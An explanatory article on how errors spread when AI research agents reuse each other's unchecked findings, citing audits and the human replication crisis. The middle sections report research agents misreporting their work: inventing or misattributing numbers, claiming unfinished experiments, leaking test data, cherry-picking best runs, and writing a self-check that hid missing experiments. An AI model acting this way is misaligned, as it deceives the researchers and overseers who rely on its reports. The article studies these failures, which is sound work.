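# Error propagation when automated researchers build on each other's unverified results

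## What does it mean for automated researchers to build on each other's results?

Error propagation among automated researchers happens when a wrong result from one AI system becomes a premise in the work of others. These systems, called research agents, are usually language models connected to tools and run in a loop. Each carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next steps within it. It may search the literature, propose a hypothesis, write and run code, interpret the output or draft a paper. Language-model systems have written complete papers since 2024. Many of the early ones worked alone and began each project from the human literature. Newer designs give the agents a shared store, meaning any archive, library, forum or memory from which agents take one another's findings.

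When automated researchers build on each other's results, they avoid rediscovering what is already known, just as human scientists do. But an agent that accepts a finding without checking it also inherits any errors in it.

### One research cycle

In a hypothetical case, agent A wants to train a small neural network and needs to choose a learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network's weights. A searches the shared store, finds nothing relevant, and trains the network once at 0.001 and once at 0.003. The second run scores better, so A records in the store that 0.003 is the best learning rate for this network. In fact 0.001 is better. A ran each setting only once, and the run at 0.003 got a lucky random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training data.

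Researcher A deposited a claim, which is a single statement of a finding that can be true or false by itself. A paper usually contains several claims, and some may be sound while others are not.

Three more agents now read the store. To avoid spending computing time on the learning rate again, all three set it to 0.003 and work on their own questions. B compares two network designs and reports that the first is better. C reports that doubling the training data improves the score. D reports that a new way of filtering the data helps. Each of these claims relies on A's claim for its justification, and this relation is called a dependency. B, C and D then add their findings to the store, and the next agents build on them.

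Suppose the second design would have won at a learning rate of 0.001. B's claim is then false, though B's only mistake was believing A. This is an inherited error, meaning a claim that is wrong or unsupported because something it depends on is wrong. C's claim is true, since more data helps at either learning rate, but C's experiment doesn't show this because it used a badly trained network. The claim is unsupported until someone reruns the experiment, so it is also an inherited error. D's code let some test examples into the training data, which would have inflated the score at any learning rate. That is an own error, meaning a mistake or fabrication made in deriving a claim, whatever the claim builds on. A's hasty conclusion from two runs was also an own error.

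B's claim depends on what A wrote because B left out the learning rate. If B had written only that the first design scores better at a learning rate of 0.003, the claim would have been true and would not have depended on anything A wrote.

A check is any test of a claim by someone or something other than its producer. Agent E could check A's claim in two ways. The first is a reproduction, in which E reruns A's code on the same data. If E does this, the same numbers come out, and E learns that A did not invent them. The second is a replication, in which E tests the claim with new data or a new implementation. If E writes a new training script and trains ten networks at each learning rate, 0.001 performs best, so A's claim fails the replication. B's study would also pass a reproduction, because the fault is not in B's code.

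In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) listed error propagation among the risks of networks of AI agents, and argued that such networks may be larger, faster and more densely connected than the human ones they replace. They also ran a small experiment in which GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles and tried to answer the questions from the latest version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. This is only a loose analogy for research, because a rewriting model has only the previous text to work from, whereas a research agent runs experiments whose results may contradict what it has read. GPT-3.5 is also a very old model by now.

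Later statements come closer to the learning-rate case. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one agent accepts another's wrong output as valid input, starting a silent chain of errors whose consequences often broaden at each step. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the conditions for such a cascade: agents treat their peers' outputs as premises, repetition makes a claim look better supported than it is, and the system stores unverified claims for reuse. A shared store for research agents meets the first condition by design. Whether it meets the last depends on what checks, if any, a finding goes through before another agent reads it, and these vary considerably among real systems.

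### Three kinds of shared store

The simplest kind is a preprint server, an archive that makes papers public without prior peer review. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) is an early one built for agents. Its users are automated "laboratories", groups of language-model agents with roles such as PhD student, engineer and professor that review literature, run experiments and write a report. When a laboratory uploads a paper, every other laboratory can retrieve it immediately. A search engine ranks the stored papers by how closely their meaning matches the query, so the ranking reflects relevance and not reliability. In the main experiment, one laboratory wrote 40 papers in a row, all aimed at using better prompting to raise the score of a small model, GPT-4o mini, on 500 mathematics problems. Before each paper, it reviewed five earlier ones from the server and five from the human literature.

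The best accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.2% when agents could read earlier agent papers, while a laboratory without access to them stalled at around 73 to 74%. Three laboratories working in parallel and reading each other's papers reached 79.8%. The agents built on what they found. For example, they followed a method named Progressive Confidence Cascade with an "improved" version, and Meta-Mirror Prompting with Meta-Mirror Prompting 2.

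Some of the papers, however, reported results that did not match the experiment. Schmidgall and Moor trace part of this to the component that repairs broken code. It sometimes deleted the core of the method to get rid of an error message, and some code printed plausible accuracies without running an experiment. They inspected code and output by hand before reporting any accuracy themselves, which protects readers of their article. But the server released papers on submission, without any check before other laboratories could use them in their literature reviews.

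In a second arrangement, agents share a literature inside one closed environment. *The Station* (Chung and Du, 2025) introduced a simulated research institute in which agents move between "rooms", and *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) extended it to questions that have no score to optimise. In the 2026 version, six agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google take turns. An agent reads its colleagues' papers in the Archive Room, then goes to the Research Center and describes an experiment in ordinary language to a coding assistant, which writes the code, runs it and sends back a report. The agent can open the code but doesn't have to. It then writes a paper and submits it to the Archive Room, where a reviewer agent accepts or rejects it under instructions modelled on those for workshops at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.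 Accepted papers stay available to every later agent.

The Station partly requires agents to build on each other's results. Before an agent starts a project, it must file a proposal with a supervising agent, and the proposal should cite at least five papers from the archive if there are enough. Every agent except the supervisor lasts at most 150 of a run's 300 ticks, so agents working near the end rely on records left by agents they can no longer question.

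The reviewer agent makes this store stricter than AgentRxiv, though perhaps by less than it seems. In the 2025 design, the reviewer scored whether a paper had extensive experiments, avoided over-generalising and did not repeat earlier work. The second criterion might well have caught B's missing condition, but a well-written fabrication could satisfy all three. The Station also has a public forum, which nobody reviews and whose threads outlast their authors. Agents can check each other's work, and Chung and Du's sample mail between agents begins "I am unable to reproduce your results", but such checks are optional. Chung and Du also report that in a variant of the Station with no research task, the agents drifted into "collective delusions", such as reading quirks of the system as evidence of consciousness.

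The third kind of store is a team's running log. *AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a team of agents, nine by default, that try to improve a computer program, such as one that predicts a property of a drug. Their shared state consists of the current best program, called the champion, a log of every completed experiment, a forum for proposals and results, and lists of dead ends. On its turn, each agent reads this state, does its job, writes back what it found and stops. Three of the nine are analysts that propose experiments. The other six each take a proposal from a queue, apply the change to the champion, train the result and compare scores.

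This system uses the measured gain to decide whether to promote a changed program. If the gain is clearly larger than the usual variation between random seeds, the program becomes the new champion immediately. If the gain is positive but smaller, the agent trains the program again with a second seed and promotes it only if both runs improve. Agent A's single lucky run would have been less likely to pass here. But the same agent does the rerun with the same code, so the rerun is not a check in the sense used here, and Agent D's leaked test examples could produce a gain in both runs.

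Experiments in AutoScientists also depend on each other more tightly than papers in a library do. A reader of AgentRxiv may ignore a paper, but every AutoScientists experiment starts from the champion and so contains all the changes promoted before it. If an agent wrongly adds a good idea to the dead-end lists, the other agents have a reason never to try it again, and no later experiment will reveal the mistake.

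The shared state can still be useful. When Gao and colleagues removed it, along with the agents' comments on each other's work, results got worse on all four test tasks. The score fell only slightly on one drug-safety task, from 0.867 to 0.853 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it fell from 0.924 to 0.435 on a task about communication between cells. Gao and colleagues also warn that the system may amplify wrong hypotheses if validation is weak.

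### Why results go unchecked

People can't check every result before others use it, because agents now produce results faster than people can examine them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) gives the most concrete account. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic or a whole field, access to papers and software, and a standing instruction to make correct and useful progress and not to stop, but no scientific ideas. The subscriptions cost 800 dollars a month. After a few weeks they had material for 45 papers in optimisation theory and physical science, 22 of them complete drafts, and 8 proposed programmes of laboratory experiments. On the first day of one run, the agents wrote more notes than the two researchers could read in a week.

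If each of these 53 items took three working days to review, one person would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months, to review them all. The three-day figure is an assumption, and the authors think it is too short for a careful check of a long draft. Even at one day per item, reviewing the items would take longer than producing them did.

The procedure did require an agent with no memory of the work to review every result. Gusev and Bernal Neira distinguish three levels at which one can establish trust: mechanical tests such as proof checkers and reruns, judgment by agents, and judgment by people. A proof checker can confirm that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement means what the paper claims. A reviewing agent may share the blind spots of the agent it reviews, and people have limited time for review.

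An episode from their runs shows how the levels interact. The agents had built a program that calculates bounds for optimisation problems, together with certificates that a separate program could verify, and they reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. Another agent later audited the work and found that the verifying program had accepted steps it should have rejected. The agents repaired it, withdrew the claim and rechecked the old records. Of these, 188 passed, and new calculations brought the total to 203. Nobody showed any of the bounds to be false, but the justification had failed, as in C's case above, this time because the verifying program was faulty. Encouragingly, agents caught this before a person had looked. The authors found no major scientific error in the part of the output they examined, but that is little evidence about the rest.

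Two people's backlog might be peculiar to their method, but there are signs of the same pressure elsewhere. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite another automated system, ScientistTwo, whose builders generated 86 papers and had human reviewers read 33 of them. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46% of those who save time by using AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* (Contaldi, 2026) examines submissions to the main preprint server for human researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science. Submissions reached a record 40,363 in September 2026, and those in mathematics doubled within a year. The growth rate jumped between December 2025 and February 2026, just after the release of models capable of long autonomous work. The timing suggests that these models contributed, but the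 cause is uncertain because the size of the increase in each field does not correspond to how many of its researchers say they use AI tools.

For agents that share a store, the delay in checking results matters more than the backlog of unchecked ones. A human reader might wait until a result has been checked, but an agent in the middle of a run has no reason to, because the store is meant to save it the work of re-establishing findings. An AgentRxiv paper took 1.36 hours on average to produce and cost about three dollars. In the three days that a person might need to check one such paper, a laboratory working around the clock would write about fifty more, and any of them could build on the first.

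## How often are automated researchers' results wrong?

How far errors spread through a shared store depends first on how many errors the agents themselves introduce. In 2026, several teams measured how common these errors are. They found them in about a quarter to all of an agent's papers, depending on the agent and the definition of a defect.

### Five kinds of own error

It helps to sort own errors by what would expose them, because a test that catches one kind can miss another entirely. Agent A from the learning-rate example, which reported that 0.003 was the best setting, could have gone wrong in any of these ways:

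| Kind of error | What agent A might have done | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented data | Wrote down a score for 0.003 without training the network | A search for the run and its output |
| Real number, wrong claim | Copied the score of a different run | Tracing the number to the run that produced it |
| Text that does not match the code | Described ten runs per setting where the script does one | Reading the code against the paper |
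| Selective reporting | Trained at 0.003 twenty times and reported only the best score | A complete list of runs |
| Wrong interpretation | Measured both scores correctly and concluded too much from them | Examining the argument, or a replication |

A's actual error was a wrong interpretation. A reproduction would usually expose invented data, unless A had typed the invented score into the script, which would then print it again. Reproduction is much less likely to catch the other kinds of error. For example, code that does something other than what the paper describes will do the same thing when rerun.

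### Most agent-written papers fail an integrity audit

The most detailed figures come from *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, several US national laboratories and other institutions. They gave nine research agents 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Ten scientists proposed the problems, each a follow-up to the proposer's own work. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published these follow-ups. Each problem came with a list of conditions that a good follow-up paper would have to meet.

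Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, had no time limit, and submitted a new paper with its code and logs. An automated judge running on OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra then answered two lists of questions about each submission. One list covered the scientist's conditions, and the other covered integrity, such as whether the paper's numbers can be traced to the logs. The agents knew these rules before they started.

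None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity list. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent said it had completed work that it had not. Many papers had more than one defect. Much like agent D, the agents in 23 papers developed their methods using held-out data, which should stay unseen until the final test. Only two papers contained hard-coded results, meaning numbers typed into a program and presented as if the program had computed them.

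A paper fails if it fails any one of the judge's integrity questions, of which there are about 18 per paper, and some of the failures are small. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026), which re-analysed the judge's verdicts, mentions one paper that reports ten random seeds where the agent ran nine, and another that reports 400 training epochs (passes through the training data) where the logs show 320. The agents failed about 20% of the questions, and 16% of papers passed all of them. If every question had an independent 20% chance of failure, only about 2% of papers would pass (0.8 to the power of 18). The actual rate is higher because the failures cluster in the weaker agents. GPT-6-Astra, the strongest agent, failed about 2% of the questions, but 4 of its 15 papers failed.

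However, the strict rule does not explain most of the failures. When Lee and colleagues passed every paper that satisfied at least 90% of the integrity questions, 104 of the 135 still failed.

Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs and found that the agent had verified its own work too leniently in 58 of them. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings each, but its launch script included them at only one setting. The agent then wrote a program to check that every experiment had run, but the program took its list of expected experiments from the same script. It reported 41 of 41 experiments complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent kept relying on this program in later reviews.

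The verdicts depend on the judge, which ran on the same model as the top-ranked agent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge, running on Claude Opus 5.5 in different software, regrade 30 of the papers. It passed 12, whereas the official judge had passed 6. Both judges found the fewest defects in papers by OpenAI's agents, more in those by Anthropic's and the most in those by agents with open-weight models, which anyone can download. So bias in the official judge towards similar models probably doesn't fully explain the ranking, but the pass rate is less certain. Human experts have not settled the disagreements between the two judges.

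### Invented numbers and misplaced ones

The audit does not distinguish numbers that an agent made up from numbers that it computed but attached to the wrong experiment, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced individual numbers by hand. They took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and excluded 45 that were settings or extraction mistakes. Of the remaining 211, 158 came from the source that the paper described. Of the other 53, 47 appeared in the agent's files but represented something else, and only 6 did not appear there at all.

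Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that misattribution is the typical failure in this benchmark. One agent reported a standard deviation as an average error. Another credited its own method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the method it was trying to beat. Others reported the result of a single seed as the average over several. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also conclude that better record-keeping would prevent much of this, for example if agents inserted numbers directly from result files instead of retyping them.

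The ratio of 47 to 6 is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because an agent's files can contain thousands of numbers, and an invented one may match something by chance. To measure this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues made reported numbers wrong by changing them by seven units in the last decimal place, and 88% of the altered numbers also occurred somewhere in the files. The patterns are better evidence than the ratio, because a chance match would rarely be the same quantity for a neighbouring experiment. A few of the matches may still be invented numbers that match by chance. One paper reports that a method multiplies the number of quantum operations by 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files is a time in seconds. The six numbers that occurred nowhere are not necessarily invented, since an agent may have computed them without saving them or quoted them from the literature.

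Searching an agent's files for a reported number is an almost useless test of whether the number is supported, because 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers in these samples passed.

The labels can also be used to estimate the share of individual numbers, not just papers, that lack the right source. After correction for how the team drew its samples, that share is between about a quarter and a third of the reported results. The estimate covers a mix of strong and weak agents and includes only numbers precise enough to trace.

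### Code that does something else

Mismatches between text and code are common outside this benchmark too. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) built ReAgent, a tool that checks an agent's report against its code by reading the code and running it. To establish the right answers for testing ReAgent, they first audited the output of AutoSOTA, an automated system that tries to improve on the best published methods in machine learning. Three Claude models searched for possible problems, and three of the researchers checked the models' findings.

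AutoSOTA had released 188 projects. The team could not audit 92 of them, mostly because datasets or trained models were missing. It found at least one mismatch between report and code in 28 of the other 96. In ten projects the code ran a substantially different method from the one in the report, and in seven it leaked test data or correct answers into development. One report, for example, attributes a fall in error from 0.1829 to 0.1539 to one technique, but the code uses a different one instead.

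Rerunning the code produced the reported numbers in 33 of the 96 projects. Eight of these 33 still had a mismatch, which rerunning the code alone would not have caught. In the example of the missing technique, a later agent that read only the report would adopt a method that nobody had tested.

ReAgent agreed with the human verdicts on mismatches in 78% of the projects, while a general coding agent on the same underlying model agreed in 42%. Even at the higher rate, an automated audit of this kind gives only a rough estimate of how many papers are sound.

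### Selective reporting and wrong conclusions

A paper can be misleading even if every number in it is real and in the right place. An agent that tries many versions of an experiment will get some high scores by luck, and if it reports only the best one, readers cannot tell whether luck produced it. The judge in *Into the Unknown* rarely recorded this problem, giving a failing mark on 5% of the relevant questions. That may be an underestimate, because the evidence is in the runs that the paper leaves out. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 research systems and found that 83% release their code but only 38% release the random seeds or execution records that an outsider would need to reconstruct what the agent ran.

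Selective reporting was prominent in InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) explain that agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They report that the agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although transcripts show they knew they were doing it. Without this selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

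Errors of interpretation are the hardest to count, because someone has to judge the argument. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, tested coding agents on discovery tasks in simulations. In 4 of 20 episodes with the main model and 3 of 8 with others, the agent's result looked right, but the reasoning behind it failed once conditions changed. In one experiment, five agents received a partly misleading hint and all rejected the false part because of the evidence, but one then defended its choice of what to measure with physics that contradicted its own data. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes a ledger that links every reported number to an output file, but such a ledger would not catch this kind of error.

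### Agents that gave up attractive claims

Other evidence is more encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two human-written machine-learning papers that were not yet public. In the main runs, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 worth of model use and rented processors for each question. A supervising agent delegated some work to subagents and had explicit instructions to double-check their reports.

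The researchers then read the logs and the code. They found five instances in which a subagent made up or misrepresented a result, and the supervising agent had caught all five before the final draft. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or distorted experiments to make a paper more attractive. Of 11 collaborators they had surveyed beforehand, 7 had expected the agents to cherry-pick results or search for favourable statistics.

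Both agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them for negative results. In one run, the agent overturned its own main claim by comparing its method with a rival under the same training budget. In the other, a replication on a second model seemed to turn a negative finding into a positive one, which would have made a better paper, but the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake.

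Five out of five is not a reliable catch rate, because the evidence covers only two research questions and a misreport that fooled the supervising agent might also have escaped the people who read the logs. The papers were not sound either. The researchers who conducted the original studies rejected both, partly because the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. One agent tried a handful of signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal exists, which the reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent was not hiding anything, but in a shared store its conclusion could do as much damage as a good idea wrongly listed as a dead end.

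### Why the rates differ

Kirgis and colleagues detected no misreporting in Claude Opus 4.8's final papers, but all 15 of its papers in *Into the Unknown* failed the integrity audit. Much of the gap is probably due to the studies' different definitions of a defect. Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception, so they are unlikely to have counted a paper that reported ten seeds when the agent ran nine. The judge in *Into the Unknown* looked for any disagreement between the paper and the record.

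The tasks and instructions differed too. Kirgis and colleagues let the agents change direction and report a failure, whereas the agents in *Into the Unknown* had to follow a detailed protocol and meet fixed targets. These requirements gave the agents more chances to depart from the plan and then write as if they had followed it. They all knew the integrity rules, so telling an agent to be accurate is evidently not enough. The supervising agent in the case studies had the more specific task of checking someone else's work.

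In *Into the Unknown*, the number of papers that passed the integrity audit varied widely by model. Among Anthropic's agents, Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 had no papers pass, and Opus 5.5 had 4 of 15. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had 6 pass, and GPT-6-Astra had 11. Each company's models ran in different software, which may explain some of the difference between companies. Long runs had more defects on average, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this pattern disappeared when they compared runs by the same agent, so run length does not seem to be the cause.

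Older figures are therefore poor guides to current agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of the cases that its builders inspected. Library Learning Space (2026) reported on a May 2026 talk by Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon, whose team had found that two systems, Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2, made up data and reported only the best of several runs. The team's preprint dates from 2025. These studies show that such behaviour occurs, but not how often it occurs in today's models.

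The measured error rate also depends on the checker. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured how well language models detect errors in papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. About eighteen months later, in July 2026, the best model found 99% in a test with one error per paper. If 60 of 100 papers contained an error, the older checkers would have found about 18 of them and the newer one about 59. Better checkers can therefore raise the measured error rate of research agents even while the agents are improving.

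The measured error rate also depends on how much of each paper is checked. The judge in *Into the Unknown* asked only two or three questions per paper about where numbers came from, and Claude Opus 5.5 did well on these. Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran a program that certifies a number if the labels around it in a result file match the sentence that reports it. It certified 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers and 76% of GPT-6-Astra's. The program fails to certify about two thirds of the numbers that people can trace, so Opus 5.5's other numbers are not necessarily wrong. But this failure rate is about the same for different agents, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that Opus 5.5 reports its headline numbers correctly and is less careful with the others.

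One audit can yield several error rates. Shen and colleagues found mismatches in 29% of the projects they could audit. If a project must also reproduce its numbers, 74% fail, though some of those may fail only because a file is missing. In one case, the file that should have held a trained model was a web page. Of all 188 projects, the audit confirmed only 13% as sound.

### Which error rate to use

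These audits mostly measured whether the paper agrees with the record of the work. None measured how often an agent's main finding is false. A claim may be true without support, like agent C's claim about more training data, or false despite perfect records, like agent A's claim about the learning rate.

In *Into the Unknown*, the share of papers with at least one integrity defect ranged from 4 in 15 for the strongest agent to 100% for six of the nine agents. With only 15 papers, the strongest agent's true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 8% and 55%.

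A reasonable range for the error rate per claim is 2% to 30%. The low end is the share of integrity questions that GPT-6-Astra failed, which is only a rough stand-in for this rate. The high end is close to the share of numbers in the mixed sample that lacked the right source. The rate per claim is more useful than the rate per paper for studying how errors spread, because an agent usually takes a particular finding from a paper rather than the whole paper. Neither end includes all errors of interpretation, so the share of claims that are wrong or unsupported for any reason could be higher.

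Error rates differ between a store of claims filled by one careful agent and one shared by many weaker agents, so a single middle figure, say 15%, would describe neither. Applying that figure to the claims agents reuse would also mean assuming that they pick claims at random. An agent looking for a method to build on will tend to choose the one with the highest score, and lucky seeds, leaked test data and selective reporting all raise scores. The claims that agents reuse may therefore be wrong more often than the average claim in the store.

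## What did errors do to later work in human science?

Human scientists have often built on results that later proved wrong, and other researchers have since measured some of the damage. This problem is usually called the "replication crisis", a term that covers both how many published findings are false and what happens to the work that relies on them. The number of false findings in a field doesn't determine the damage, because hundreds may go unused while a single one can introduce errors into thousands of papers.

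### How many positive findings are true?

A positive finding is a report that a relationship exists, for example between a gene and a disease. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, derived the share of such findings that are true from three quantities. R is the ratio of real to nonexistent relationships among those a field tests. Power, or 1 − β, is the probability that a study detects a real relationship. α is the probability that a study reports a relationship when none exists, and researchers usually set it at 0.05.

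For every nonexistent relationship it tests, the field also tests R real ones. The real ones yield (1 − β)R positive findings on average, and the nonexistent one yields α. The share of positive findings that are true, called the positive predictive value or PPV, is therefore:

PPV = (1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α)

Suppose R is 0.1, power is 0.8, α is 0.05 and the researchers make no mistakes. Of 1,100 hypotheses, 100 are true and 1,000 are false. The studies produce positive results for 80 of the true hypotheses and, by chance, 50 of the false ones, so about 62% of the 130 positive findings are true and 38% are false.

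Ioannidis then accounted for bias and competition. Bias is the proportion of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive, for instance because they dropped inconvenient data. Competition means that several teams test the same hypothesis and readers notice if any team gets a positive result. The table shows the results of applying these and two other changes to the same 1,100 hypotheses.

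| Situation | Positive findings from the 100 true hypotheses | Positive findings from the 1,000 false ones | Share of positive findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One study per hypothesis | 80 | 50 | 62% |
| Power of 0.2 instead of 0.8 | 20 | 50 | 29% |
| Bias of 0.1 | 82 | 145 | 36% |
| Ten teams, at least one positive | 100 | 401 | 20% |
| Two independent studies, both positive | 64 | 2.5 | 96% |

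An agent that runs an experiment ten times and reports only the best result is in much the same position as the ten teams. The last row shows why Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, were more hopeful than Ioannidis. But that row assumes that there is no bias and that the two studies do not tend to make the same mistakes.

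The formula's result depends on the values put into it, so it cannot establish that most findings are false. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but called the proof partly circular. They argued that under Ioannidis's model, even a very good study can provide only modest evidence for an effect. Researchers have to repeat the studies to learn the actual rate of false findings.

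### About half of findings replicate in the social sciences

The best-known replication attempt is the Open Science Collaboration's from 2015, which repeated 100 studies published in three psychology journals in 2008. *Confounds in "Failed" Replications* reports that slightly over 60% of the originally significant results failed to replicate. It also describes several failed replications that the original researchers traced to problems in the replication data, so replications can contain errors too.

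A much larger programme, SCORE, involved 865 researchers and published its results in April 2026, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers in fields from economics to education. It found a significant effect in the same direction for 55% of the claims, or 49% when each paper counts once. Other definitions of successful replication gave rates from 29% to 75%. Replications also often failed in an earlier cancer biology project, where fewer than half of 50 experiments held up, according to The New York Times (2026).

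The share of original claims that are true may be higher than the replication rate, so the results don't show that half of the claims were false. The typical SCORE replication was almost certain to detect an effect as large as the original one. But the median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, and a replication can easily miss a real effect that small.

An exaggerated claim can still make later findings less reliable, even if nobody repeats it. A researcher who believes a correlation is 0.25 will plan a follow-up study with about 120 participants to get a power of 0.8. If the true value is 0.10, the study needs about 780 participants, and with 120 its power is only about 0.2. In the table above, that drop in power reduces the share of positive findings that are true from 62% to 29%.

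### Citations after a failed replication or a retraction

Citations are the most convenient measure of how much later work uses a finding. But a citation does not prove that the later work depends on the finding, because researchers also cite papers to criticise them or out of habit.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined 80 papers that three large projects had tried to replicate. The papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations by the end of 2019 than those that succeeded. The failed papers gained about 16 more citations a year, and the gap did not close after the replication results came out. Only 12% of the later citations examined in the study acknowledged the failure.

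Experts who bet on the outcomes predicted fairly well which papers would fail. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suspect that reviewers apply lower standards to interesting results, though their data cannot show this. One remedy they mention is the registered report, which a journal accepts based on the study plan alone.

Two other studies examined whether citations fell after a failed replication. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed 98 psychology articles and estimated that citations fell 5% to 9% after a failed replication relative to a successful one, a drop not statistically distinguishable from zero. Fewer than 3% of the articles citing the originals also cited the replication. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, compared the citations of 228 papers that had failed to replicate with each paper's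 own earlier trend. They found a 14% drop, which grew over time. The two results are compatible, since Clark and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting the immediate drop takes about 100 failed papers, and von Hippel had fewer. Even by the larger estimate, a paper that fails to replicate keeps most of its citations.

Retraction, the public withdrawal of a paper, has a stronger effect. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, compared 11,788 retracted biomedical papers with others from the same journals and years. Before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the others. This fell to 0.66 times in the year after retraction and 0.47 times a year later. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, found that only 5.4% of 13,252 passages citing a retracted paper after its retraction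 acknowledged the retraction.

Late timing may explain why some retractions do less to reduce citations. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* (2026) describes a study of 172 clinical trial reports by one nutrition researcher. Retractions and other editorial notices made little difference to how often the reports were cited. The notices appeared an average of five years after publication, when citations were at or near their natural peak.

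It is harder to find out whether the citing papers were themselves wrong. Mohasel Arjomandi found that papers citing already retracted work had about three times the odds of later retraction, compared with papers from the same journal and year. Inherited error may explain some of this, but dishonest authors may also cite each other. Paper mills, which sell fabricated papers, produce clusters of papers that do this. Most of the later retracted papers (84%) had cited no retracted work, so searching reference lists for retractions would have missed them.

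Investigators traced one error through two steps of citation, starting with a trial of omega-3 supplements for lung disease that a journal retracted in 2008 because of falsified data. Hsiao and Schneider recount that the investigators found 35 papers that had described the trial's methods or results after its retraction, and 161 further citations of those papers. In 23 of the 161, the citing paper relied on information from the trial without citing it directly, so a reader who checked only the reference list would have had no warning.

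### Candidate genes for depression

Large studies eventually overturned much of the earlier research on the genetics of depression. For years, researchers had focused on candidate genes, chosen because a theory of the brain suggested they should matter. By 2013, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a search for genetic associations with depression returned more than 1,500 articles. Researchers had tested almost 200 genes, and few groups agreed.

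Researchers usually tried to settle the disagreements by pooling studies, but even the pooled samples were often too small. One analysis combined seven studies of a variant in a serotonin receptor gene, with about 1,700 people. The estimated effect was so small that the pooled sample had only about 6% power to detect it, and 80% power would have required more than 55,000 people. At 6% power and with R at 0.1, the PPV formula implies that about 11% of positive findings are true.

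In *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, Border and colleagues (2019) tested the 18 genes that researchers had studied for depression at least ten times. They recorded their analysis plan in advance and used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. The results did not support the earlier findings, including claims that a gene matters only in combination with a stressful environment. They concluded that the early hypotheses were wrong and that the many reported associations were probably false positives.

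These studies took their choice of gene from earlier work, but most were not wrong simply because they copied an earlier result. Each team that collected new data could have found nothing. With so many attempts, though, some teams got apparent confirmations by chance. If ten teams test a gene that has no effect, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them reports an association, which then gives others a reason to test the gene again.

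Warnings existed long before 2019. Moonesinghe and colleagues cited a survey of genetic associations with common diseases in which only 6 of the 166 associations studied at least three times replicated consistently. The large study did not immediately end candidate-gene research, and *Association study of six candidate genes with major depressive disorder* appeared in 2021.

### Cells with the wrong label

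Errors also spread through laboratory materials. Biologists grow human cells in cultures called cell lines, which can multiply indefinitely and are shared between laboratories. If cells from a fast-growing line get into another culture, they can take over while the label stays the same. A researcher may then publish findings about lung cancer that in fact come from liver cells.

The most notorious contaminant is HeLa, a cell line taken in 1951 from Henrietta Lacks's cervical cancer. *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification* reports that Stanley Gartler showed in 1967 that HeLa had taken over 18 other lines. Walter Nelson-Rees later identified more than 40 contaminated cultures, and both researchers met with disbelief and resentment.

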